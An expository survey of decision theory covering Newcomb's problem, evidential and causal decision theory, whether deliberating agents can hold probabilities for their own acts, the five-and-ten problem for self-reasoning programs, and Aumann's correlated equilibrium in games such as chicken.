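Herrmann and colleagues do not claim to have solved every problem raised by treating an agent as part of her own world. Herrmann in particular thinks the framework needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over anything. "I take the bus" and "it rains" are propositions of the same kind, and the probability measure does not mark the first as up to her. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the related point that identifying the propositions an agent can make true at will already requires a causal judgement.

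### Newcomb's problem

The lack of any mark of control makes a practical difference in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the usual version, the second box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone and nothing if it expected her to take both. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever she does:

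| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, the desirabilities are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the highest desirability, so it recommends taking one box. But taking both leaves the agent $1,000 better off whatever the box contains, and her choice can't change its contents, so dominance favours taking both. The conflict doesn't require a highly reliable predictor. Jeffrey calls high reliability a red herring, and with these prizes taking one box has the higher desirability whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

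The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also draws the table with different columns:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates. The probability of "right" is 0.99 in both rows, so someone who puts these columns into Savage's formula gets $990,000 and $11,000 again. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts, and each table meets this requirement in a different sense. "Right" and "wrong" are independent of her act in probability, but her act helps to cause them, since whether a fixed prediction is right depends on what she does. "Full" and "empty" are causally independent of her act but not independent in probability. In ordinary problems such as the traveller's bus, the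 same columns are independent in both senses, so nobody has to choose between the two senses.

### Facts outside the agent's control

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They replace the conditional probability of a state given the act with the probability of a counterfactual, "if I did A, S would be true", as Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a 1972 letter. In Newcomb's problem, the choice would not change the contents of the boxes, so the probability that the opaque box would be full is the same for both acts. If that probability is p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so causal decision theory recommends taking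 both whatever p is.

Counterfactuals cause trouble when chance is involved. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and the probabilities of "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" may then not add up to one. Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, uses dependency hypotheses instead. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. With K standing for these hypotheses, the expected utility of an act is

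EU(A) = Σ P(K) u(K & A).

P(K) is the same for every act, as in Savage's formula. The four columns of the driver's second table, such as "intact only if she pays", are simple dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, all the probability goes to "full either way" and "empty either way", and none to "full only if she takes one box". Skyrms's version similarly separates the facts outside the agent's influence from those within it. For each combination of outside facts, such as a coin's bias, Skyrms averages over the act's possible results, such as how the coin lands. Skyrms then averages over the combinations.

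Joyce's version shows most directly how causal theory can work inside Jeffrey's algebra. Suppose the agent is undecided between taking one box and taking both, and her probabilities are 0.495 for "one box, full", 0.005 for "one box, empty", 0.005 for "both, full" and 0.495 for "both, empty". To suppose that the agent takes one box, an evidential theorist deletes the two "both" cases and scales up the rest, which makes "full" 99 per cent likely. Joyce instead moves the probability of each deleted case to the most similar case in which she takes one box. The 0.005 from "both, full" goes to "one box, full" and the 0.495 from "both, empty" goes to "one box, empty", so "full" has probability 0.5. Taking one box then has an expected value of $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of $501,000.

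Causal theorists have thus brought back Savage's division between acts and states, but as part of the agent's own opinion about what she can influence. Her acts can still have probabilities, and those probabilities affect p. If she is undecided, p is 0.5, and if she is sure that she will take both boxes, p is 0.01. (Whether she may have such probabilities while she is still deciding is a separate dispute.)

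### What each side says the other loses

Lewis admires Jeffrey's theory as simple and elegant, but says that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". A more realistic example comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might incline people to smoke and separately give them cancer. (Smoking does in fact cause cancer.) In Jeffrey's version, 30 per cent of people have the gene. Of these, 90 per cent smoke and 20 per cent get cancer, while of those without it, 50 per cent smoke and 1 per cent get cancer. The probability of cancer is then 9.3 per cent for a smoker and 2.5 per cent for a non-smoker, although smoking does no harm in this example. If someone who enjoys smoking gives it up to improve these odds, her choice is evidence that she lacks the gene but has no effect on whether she has it.

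Evidential theorists answer this case with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by causing a craving, she can notice the craving, and once she knows about it, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence that she has the gene. The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the argument to all rational agents who know their own beliefs and desires. For them, evidential theory would agree with causal theory even in Newcomb's problem. But some people don't know what motivates them, and a predictor may know more about how an agent decides than she does.

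The main complaint against causal theorists is that they end up with less money. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that everyone who took one box would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. They can agree that it would be wise, before the predictor makes its prediction, to become the kind of person who takes one box, while insisting that taking one box afterwards is a mistake.

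Evidential theorists also say that causal theory is less simple than theirs, because it needs an account of causation and Jeffrey's formula does not. Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer for either table of Newcomb's problem, while Lewis's works only if the columns are dependency hypotheses. Later causal theorists, including Joyce, found formulas without this restriction, but these formulas need more complicated utilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which models learning agents who are part of their environment, uses evidential reasoning partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal intervention.

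Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, notes that decades of debate have produced no consensus, and partly blames authors who say that one theory does better than another without defining "better". Sjölander proposes imagining that a whole population is made to follow a theory, and measuring the resulting utility. In Newcomb's problem, the better rule would then depend on timing. If the population adopts the theory before the predictor fills the boxes, a rule of taking one box makes people richer, but if it adopts the theory afterwards, a rule of taking both does. Comparing average winnings means comparing people who face differently filled boxes, whereas the dominance argument compares two options for one person whose box is already full or empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory is more popular than evidential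 decision theory among philosophers who distinguish the two.

### Jeffrey's repair

Jeffrey came to accept that taking both boxes was right, and in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he tried to reach this answer without mentioning causes. He separated the decision to perform an act from the act itself. A decision is ratifiable if the act it selects has the highest desirability by the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally decided on it. Suppose she decides to take one box and is now 99 per cent sure that it is full. If taking the second box at the last moment would not alter that probability, taking only the first is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she decides to take both, the figures are $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so that decision is ratifiable.

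The argument assumes that once she knows her decision, the act gives no further evidence about the box. That assumption fails if the predictor foresees what she will physically do, including any last-minute change. Ratifiability also has other problems. In *Death in Damascus*, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo at midnight and will be waiting in the predicted city. Once he decides on either city, the other looks safer, so neither decision is ratifiable. He can avoid this problem by tossing a coin, if Death can't predict the toss.

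Skyrms makes the definition of ratifiability exact by placing Savage's states inside Jeffrey's algebra. An act is ratifiable if no other act has a higher Savage expected utility, using the probabilities of the states given that the agent performs the act being assessed. Ratifiability so defined can't always reconcile the two theories. Suppose a "nice demon", certain to be right, has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform. It pays 1 for the first act or 2 for the second if it predicted that act, and nothing if it predicted wrongly. The agent starts out 90 per cent sure that it predicted the first. Both acts are ratifiable. Jeffrey's formula values the first at 1 and the second at 2, while Savage's values them at 0.9 and 0.2, so the theories still disagree about which to choose.

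Many causal theorists adopted the idea of ratifiability, but Jeffrey gave it up as a solution and later argued that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. If the predictor's 99 per cent accuracy holds in both directions, 99 per cent of full boxes also go to people who take one box. These figures imply that the agent's probability of taking one box is one-half. But making up her mind means moving that probability towards 0 or 1, so at least one of the figures has to change while she deliberates. Jeffrey says that in an ordinary decision the probabilities of results given acts stay fixed, and he thinks that in Newcomb's problem they would not. The agent would be finding out what she was already disposed to do. Joyce disagrees, because the agent can regard her decision as the cause of her act however well somebody else has predicted it.

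## Can a person who is still deciding assign a probability to her own choice?

Jeffrey's last argument about Newcomb's problem assumed that a person has a probability for each of her options while she deliberates, and that these probabilities move towards 0 or 1 as she makes up her mind. Some philosophers deny that she has these probabilities. Wolfgang Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) made it a principle that a decision model must not contain probabilities, explicit or implicit, for the acts under consideration. Savage's tables satisfy this principle, but Jeffrey's algebra does not.

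The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up a similar view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, she gives them no probability at all. Most defenders of either version accept that other people can predict her choice and that she can predict her own later choices.

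The strong version affects more than acts. The driver in the windshield example thinks that breakage has a probability of 0.02 if she pays the man and 0.9 if she doesn't. If she also thought that the windshield had a 0.46 probability of being broken tonight, she could work out her probability of paying:

P(pay) = (0.46 − 0.9) / (0.02 − 0.9) = 0.5.

So while she is deciding, she can't have a probability for the broken windshield either. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence.

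### A bet on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi treat a person's probabilities as guides to action, and she reveals them in the bets she will accept. Suppose she is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. They take her betting rate, 90/200 = 0.45, as her probability for rain. Only the ratio matters, so she should also consider $9 a fair price for a bet that pays $20 if it rains.

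Now let the bet be on her own act. In an example from Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, a diner is choosing between red and white wine. Suppose that white is worth $4 more to her than red, and that somebody offers her one of two bets that she will order red. The table shows what each order is worth to her, counting red without a bet as zero:

| | No bet | Pays $10 for a bet worth $15 if she orders red | Pays $4 for a bet worth $6 if she orders red |
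|---|---|---|---|
| Order red | $0 | $5 | $2 |
| Order white | $4 | −$6 | $0 |

Without a bet she orders white, which is worth $4. The first bet lets her get $5 by ordering red, so she buys it and orders red. With the second bet she can get at most $2, so she refuses it and orders white. Yet both bets cost two-thirds of their payout, and if they were on rain, anyone who gave rain a probability above two-thirds would buy either one. Here each bet works as a payment for ordering red, and she buys it only if the payment exceeds $4. Her response therefore shows how much she prefers white, not how likely she thought she was to order red. The prices and payouts come from Rabinowicz, who uses them to reconstruct a brief argument of Spohn's.

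The same difficulty arises in the theory of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by a person's choices among gambles. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) compares these choices to a bank of switches, one for each gamble, which she can set to "accept" or "decline". The settings reveal her beliefs. If she is also offered a gamble on the position of one of the switches, it just adds a reward for setting that switch one way, so accepting it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks that setting is.

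In Levi's further argument, the diner is offered a bet that costs $9.99 and pays $10 if she orders white. She wants white anyway, so she gains a cent by buying the bet and ordering white. The same reasoning works at any price below $10, so her betting rate for white is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will order white, and by the weak version of the thesis red is no longer an option for her. The same would happen in every decision, so only rational options would remain and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up act credences.

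### Can there be a probability without a betting rate?

Rabinowicz objects that buying a bet on red is not the same as deciding to order red. A diner who isn't sure she will order red may sensibly refuse a bet that pays only if she does. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she has any doubt that she will swerve. The diner could be sure of ordering red only if she were certain of her own rationality, which the weak version of the thesis doesn't allow.

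Rabinowicz then repairs Spohn's argument by assuming only that the diner thinks she will probably follow through. The offer of a large bet on red then makes her more likely to order red, so her response can't measure the probability she had before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts that the diner has no betting rate for her options, but concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. A probability is a strength of belief, and bets are one way to measure it, but they fail when the offer changes the belief. This can happen with ordinary events too, for instance if the person offering a bet on a horse seems to know something about the race.

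Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not change the diner's incentives. She agrees to a price for a bet that pays $10 if she orders red, without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose her probability for red is 0.7, so the bet is worth $7. At a price of $6 she might have to sell it for less than it is worth, and at $8 she might have to buy it for more. If she judges the arrangement by its worst expected value, she will accept only a price of $7. Because she has no idea whether she will buy or sell, the arrangement gives her no reason to order either wine. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare. The method also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she would decline even at $7.

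Spohn also argued, more simply, that act credences are useless because a person chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that act credences could help her decide what to think about, since there is little point in considering an unattractive option that she will almost certainly reject. They also help explain why the man in *Death in Damascus* keeps changing his mind, since each city looks worse to him as he becomes more likely to choose it. Spohn replied privately that these answers wrongly treat decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation.

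Joyce gives act credences a larger role in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), which argues that they are hard to measure but not incoherent, and that we need them to explain how deliberation leads to action. As white begins to look better to the diner, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Forming beliefs about the weather this way would be wishful thinking, but a belief about her own decision can make itself true, so any degree of confidence she has in it provides its own evidence. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably order white, so I should" is bad reasoning, and leaves an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility.

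Hájek points out that the diner already has evidence about what she will order, and in the afternoon she may give red a probability of one-half. On Levi's view, this probability disappears when she starts to deliberate at seven o'clock and returns in some form when she has decided. But the usual rule is that people should change their probabilities only in response to evidence, and she has learned nothing that would justify the disappearance. Hájek adds that even while deliberating, she can surely judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. In another of his cases, someone knows a great deal about an unidentified person's options and habits, forms probabilities for what that person will choose, and then discovers that she is the person. It would be odd if this discovery wiped out her probabilities.

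Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers Rabinowicz that a person who is choosing controls both the bet and the act. "Buy the bet and order red" is then a single option, and she can't doubt that she would carry out both parts. If she considers the bet separately, as though she had to wait and see what she would order, she has stopped deliberating about the wine, and nobody denies that she may then make predictions. Levi also says that the argument holds only if probabilities are betting rates. He grants that a deliberator can have act credences of another kind without being incoherent, but says they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation.

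After these concessions, the two sides still disagree about whether a probability that doesn't help to determine expected values has any use. Both agree that ordinary bets can't measure the diner's probability of ordering red. Rabinowicz's strongest example is *Death in Damascus*, where the man's probability for his own act does affect how good the act looks to him. But Levi denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, because its probabilities imply probabilities for the acts, and the same objection would apply to *Death in Damascus*.

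### What counts as a credence?

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. For Ramsey, a belief must respond to evidence, so a half-formed intention to order white wine is not a belief. Joyce calls such an intention a special, self-fulfilling kind of belief. Yet in a later paper Joyce says that a deliberating agent can legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, which Liu and Price take to be Levi's thesis in other words. They also imagine an agent with a phone that predicts her choices from her restaurant bookings. She has credences about her own acts while she deliberates if the phone counts as part of her, but may have none otherwise.

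In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply to Hájek by pointing out that gaps in a person's probabilities are not unusual. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent sure, and she has no new figure yet. Liu and Price acknowledge that Marple has new evidence, while the diner may have none. To explain the diner's gap, they use an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I think about the weather and not about my mind. Similarly, if the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order it, the second question just sends him back to the first, because he can find out what he will do only by deciding.

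This explains why the guest does not normally consult the evidence about himself, but it doesn't show that the evidence no longer counts. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses a case where such evidence seems to matter. Someone who has kept 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. Another person will certainly train but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the first runner would be mistaken to regard her 30 per cent as the second runner does, because keeping a resolution is up to her and winning a lottery is not. The first runner can still use the figure, for example to decide that she needs a training partner. But months of training involve many later choices, which Levi and Ramsey allow people to predict. The case therefore doesn't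 settle whether the diner can predict what she is about to say to the waiter.

By 1999 Spohn had relaxed the principle, accepting that people can assign probabilities to their future acts but not to present ones. *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) made the decision itself a variable. An ordinary decision model, with its options, beliefs and desires, describes the state of mind that leads to an act. Spohn's larger "reflexive" model includes this state of mind as one of the causes of the act. The larger model can give the act a probability, while the original principle still applies to the smaller one. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the act can then both be effects of the same state of mind. Someone who evaluates possible states of mind by their effects has a causal reason to prefer the one that leads to taking one box. This works only if the state of mind is in place before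 the predictor makes its prediction, and a person who first hears of the boxes afterwards could well dispute that it was.

### A bonus for acting irrationally

Gaifman's *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) supports Spohn and Levi without relying on bets. In its example, Adam sees two boxes with $10 in each and can take the left one or both. Mr Z, a perfect reasoner whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally, that is, if he does one thing while believing he would gain more by doing another.

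Without the promise, Adam should take both boxes and get $20. Taking only one would then be irrational, so he might take one and expect $110. But expecting $110 makes taking one box rational, so he gets no bonus and leaves with $10. He might then try taking both as the irrational choice, expecting $120. That expectation makes taking both rational, so he leaves with $20. Choosing either option in order to win the bonus makes the choice rational, so he doesn't get the bonus.

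Suppose Adam realises this, gives up on the bonus and takes both boxes for the sake of the $20. That now seems to be the only rational choice, so taking one box would be irrational and would earn the bonus. This gives him a reason to take one box again. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because that is a third option, which he would also be choosing for a reason.

Gaifman compares the promise to the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He argues that Adam cannot use the promise as a reason, so he should ignore it and take the $20. Other people can still make sense of the promise. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing that he was throwing away $10, Mr Z would owe him $100.

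Gaifman draws a general rule from this, the acyclicity principle, under which a person's reasons for choosing an option can refer to any of her options but not to her choosing one of them. He makes an exception for signals to other people, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know he chose to come. An estimate of how likely she is to choose an option refers to her choosing it, so it can't be one of her reasons. Gaifman doesn't object to a model that contains such estimates as long as they don't influence the choice. Joyce could accept much of this, since he doesn't let the probability of an act count as a reason for it.

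The principle also applies to other people's predictions. Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. She follows the advice of anyone who has made at least five predictions and been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise she follows her heart, which tells her to lend. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, warns Eve not to lend the money but predicts that she will. If Eve takes the advice, the prediction is wrong and Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78 per cent, so Eve should have followed her heart. If Eve lends the money, the prediction is right and the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, so she should have taken the advice. Gaifman proposes that Eve use the warning but leave the prediction about her own choice out of her deliberation.

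### The five-and-ten problem

Such information is harder to leave out when the decision maker is a program that can reason about its own code. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and gets whichever it takes. Given its own code and the rules of the situation, the program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

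The program can end up taking the $5. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.
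4. So if S has a proof that the program can find, S is true. The program can establish this by studying its own code.
5. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 says that a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and if the search is long enough, the program finds it and takes the $5.

The logic is valid. S is true in the logician's sense of "if", but false as a statement about what would have happened, because the program would have received $10 if it had taken the $10. The program's mistake is to rely on the logician's "if" when its choice requires a statement about what would happen.

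Adam's reason for his choice defeats itself and the program's makes itself true, but both break Gaifman's principle. The program's does so because the proof of S depends on the program not choosing the $10. One remedy, called playing chicken with the universe, is a rule that the program must immediately take any option it proves it won't take. If it proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, so no such proof can exist in a consistent system. This is a mechanical version of Levi's weak thesis, because the program can't rule out an option before it has chosen. The rule doesn't explain what makes a statement about an untaken option correct.

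### Are the alternatives real?

In Savage's model, the traveller has no proposition about which row she will pick, so none of these circles can arise. The economist Itzhak Gilboa thinks that real people can avoid them only by deceiving themselves. *Decision theory presupposes free will* (List 2024) quotes his argument from a 2007 paper. A rational person has to consider worlds in which she makes different choices. She also has to learn from experience, including experience of herself, so she knows that she will not jump out of the window. She must therefore consider worlds she knows are impossible. Gilboa concludes that free will is an illusion, because it requires a person to suspend some of her knowledge about herself, but that rational choice requires it.

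In reply, List argues that predictable choices can still be free. He doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict that he won't order a beer in a bar, but he could. This answers Gilboa's argument as stated, since a person can know that she won't jump without knowing that she can't. A formal difficulty remains if she is completely certain that she won't, because Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of jumping divides by the probability of jumping, which is then zero. But Levi would say that jumping is then not one of her options, and if she gives it even a one-in-a-billion probability, she can evaluate it without suspending any knowledge.

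List himself argues that decision theory makes sense only if people have real alternatives. Advising someone to choose an option is pointless if she can't choose it, and trivial if she can't choose anything else. Explaining choices requires alternatives too. Suppose a shopper picks the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and the banana when offered only the banana and the coconut. An economist infers her preferences by comparing what she picked with what was available. If she could have picked only one fruit each time, the economist would have to rely instead on which fruits she wrongly believed she could pick, and nobody can observe that. List adds that scientists usually accept the existence of things their best explanations require, such as gravity, so we have provisional grounds for accepting free will.

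The point about advice is stronger than the point about explanation, because an explanation can compare alternatives that were never open. Physicists can explain the path of a light ray by showing that it takes less time than neighbouring paths, and nobody concludes that the light had a choice. List could answer that physicists can also explain the path without comparing it with others, whereas we have no good explanation of how people shop or vote that doesn't compare alternatives. His case for free will therefore depends on nobody finding one. It also concerns alternatives at the level of people, not particles. List argues that physics is the wrong place to look for choices, so decision theory doesn't support the existence of the gaps in the laws of physics that some people think free will requires.

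Predictability does cause trouble when the person choosing learns the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a man who always does the opposite of what a machine predicts. Even if the machine has complete information about him and he uses no randomness, it can't tell him a correct prediction. It could still predict him correctly by hiding the prediction from him, but this isn't possible when he predicts his own choice, because he knows what he has predicted.

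## What happens in a game when each player's action is part of the state of the world?

In a game, each player has to predict people who are still deciding and who are trying to predict her. In 1982 the journal *Management Science* published an exchange on whether this calls for a special theory. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) treated it as ordinary decision-making under uncertainty, in which a player should form probabilities for her opponents' moves, as the traveller does for the traffic, and then maximise expected utility. According to Levi's *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), Kadane and Larkey expected no more from the theory because no rule of rationality fixes those probabilities and whether an opponent is rational is itself an empirical question.

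The game of chicken shows what follows. Ann and Bob are driving towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Ann gives probability q to Bob swerving, then swerving is worth 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q to her and driving straight is worth 7q, so she should drive straight if q is above two-thirds. If both drivers are 80 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both drive straight and crash without breaking any of Savage's rules.

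Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this approach ignores important information: the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. That information is enough to predict the opponent's action in the prisoner's dilemma, where confessing is always the best reply. It helps less in chicken, where each action is the best reply to one of the other driver's actions.

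Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, combined the two positions. His players assign probabilities to everything, including each other's choices. It is also common knowledge that they are all rational, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### A state that lists every player's action

Aumann's states of the world specify everything that any player might be uncertain about, including, unlike Savage's, the action that each player takes. Besides the game itself, the model consists of

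- a finite set of states
- an information partition for each player, which sorts the states into groups that she cannot tell apart, so that she learns which group contains the true state and nothing more
- a prior for each player, which is her probability distribution over the states before she learns anything
- a function for each player that gives her action in every state, and gives the same action throughout each group, because she knows what she is doing.

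A small model of chicken has three states:

| State | Ann | Bob | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swerves | swerves | 1/3 |
| 2 | swerves | drives straight | 1/3 |
| 3 | drives straight | swerves | 1/3 |

Suppose each driver knows only their own action. Ann can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 1 from state 3. Both start from the probabilities in the last column, so they have a common prior, but they can still disagree once they know their own actions. In state 2, Ann thinks there is an even chance that Bob will swerve, while Bob knows that he won't.

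A player is Bayes rational at a state if no other action would give her a higher expected payoff, given her information there. In states 1 and 2, swerving gives Ann an expected payoff of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and driving straight would give her 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. In state 3 she knows that Bob will swerve, so she gets 7 by driving straight and would get 6 by swerving. The game is symmetric, so the same figures apply to Bob, and both drivers are rational in every state.

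### Why rational players reach a correlated equilibrium

Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A hypothetical referee draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player her own action. The probability distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from her assigned action while the others follow theirs. Drawing the three states of chicken with equal probability is a correlated equilibrium, and each driver gets (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5 on average.

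Chicken also has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives straight. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability two-thirds and has an expected payoff of 4⅔, and they crash one time in nine. The drivers' expected payoffs add up to 9, 9 and 9⅓ in these equilibria and to 10 in the correlated one, so no lottery among the Nash equilibria could match the correlated equilibrium's total.

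Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. If p(j, k) is the probability that Ann plays j and Bob plays k, and h(j, k) is Ann's payoff, then her side of the condition is

Σ p(j, k) [h(j, k) − h(q, k)] ≥ 0

for every pair of her actions j and q, where the sum is over Bob's actions k. These inequalities are linear. In chicken they permit a probability of one-half for both drivers swerving and one-quarter for each of the states in which only one swerves, which raises the average payoff to 5.25.

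Aumann proved that if the players have a common prior and every player is Bayes rational at every state, the distribution of their actions across states is a correlated equilibrium.

1. Take any rule g by which Ann might depart from her action, such as "drive straight whenever I would have swerved". Her action is the same throughout each group P of her partition, so the replacement is too.
2. Ann is rational, so within each group her own action does at least as well as the replacement: E(h(s) | P) ≥ E(h(g(s_Ann), s_Bob) | P).
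3. Multiplying each inequality by the probability of its group and adding them up gives E(h(s)) ≥ E(h(g(s_Ann), s_Bob)).
4. No rule for departing therefore raises Ann's expected payoff. The same argument works for Bob with the same probabilities, and this is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

The converse also holds, because the referee's possible draws can serve as the states.

The theorem requires neither a referee nor a coin toss. Aumann doubted that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. In his model, Ann knows what she will do, and the probabilities express Bob's uncertainty about it. Bob can also be unsure what Ann believes about him. When he swerves, he can't tell whether she gives his swerving a probability of one-half or is certain of it. In the Nash equilibrium with randomising, by contrast, each driver acts as if they knew exactly what the other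 believed.

In a game with three players, one player may expect the other two to act alike. Aumann gives the example of a player whose opponents went to the same business school, but who doesn't know what the school teaches. In one of his games, such a belief lets every player get a payoff of 2, while no Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1.

### The view from outside the game

In state 1, Ann swerves, so the model seems to take away her freedom to do anything else. Aumann answers that the model describes the point of view of an outside observer, who does not know in advance what the players will want to do. The state includes Ann's action because other people are uncertain about it. Ann also has to take the observer's view and consider states she knows are false, because Bob doesn't know they are false and she needs to work out what he will do.

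A further puzzle is how Ann's own choice can help her guess Bob's. By the common prior, Bob swerves half the time when Ann swerves and always when she drives straight. Jeffrey's formula therefore values swerving at 4 and driving straight at 7, so if she followed it she would always drive straight. Aumann replies that she conditions on the information that leads to her choice, not on the choice. Suppose this information is a remark about Bob's mood. If she has heard the remark that would lead her to swerve, there is an even chance that Bob will swerve, and driving straight would not raise that chance.

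This answer requires that a player's information about the others stay the same whichever action she considers. This fails if they can find out what she has done. In an example from Frahm's *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality* (2015), Mary books a table at one of two restaurants and can't tell Joe which, but Joe will phone to ask where the booking is. *Strategies as states* (2007) identifies this kind of case as the main difficulty in putting actions into states. If a player's move is revealed by another player's information, her predictions vary with her own action, and she may choose an action that is worse for her than some alternative whatever the others do. Plausible restrictions on the players' information partitions rule this out. Guarino and Tsakas, in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, call the corresponding condition on beliefs Action Independence,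 and show that it is equivalent to a suitable ban on mutually acceptable bets.

Aumann has thus moved the Cartesian separation to the observer, who has a probability for every action in the game and takes none herself. The partitions and priors are not events in the model, so no player can be uncertain about them. Aumann argues that a state that left open what Bob can distinguish would be incomplete, and that the modeller should split it into several states.

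Some of the separation also remains for the players. Ann calculates that driving straight would be worth 3.5 by going back to the original payoff table, where she can vary her action, the row, while the probabilities of Bob's columns stay fixed.

### If Ann had driven straight

In state 2, Ann swerves and Bob drives straight. If Ann had also driven straight, they would have crashed, but none of the three states contains a crash. She drives straight only in state 3, where Bob swerves. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno concludes that a model of this kind cannot be used to discuss rational choice, because it does not specify what would happen if a player did something else.

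One remedy is to add a rule that picks, for each state and each alternative action, the state that would have resulted. If the rule picks state 3 whenever Ann drives straight instead of swerving, she believes that driving straight would give her a payoff of 7, and swerving is irrational. If the rule holds Bob's action fixed, it leads from state 1 to state 3 and from state 2 to a fourth state with a crash. The expected payoff of driving straight is then 3.5, as Aumann says. The model has to include the fourth state, even though its probability is zero.

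Bonanno compares several such rules. Hyun Song Shin's rule assumes that Ann would have the same beliefs about Bob if she acted differently, and it agrees with Aumann's definition of rationality. Eduardo Zambrano's rule judges an action by the beliefs she would have in the state where she acts differently, which can give a different result. Oliver Board's rule uses her beliefs about what her action would cause, and it matches Aumann's definition if she believes that Bob's action would stay the same if she changed hers.

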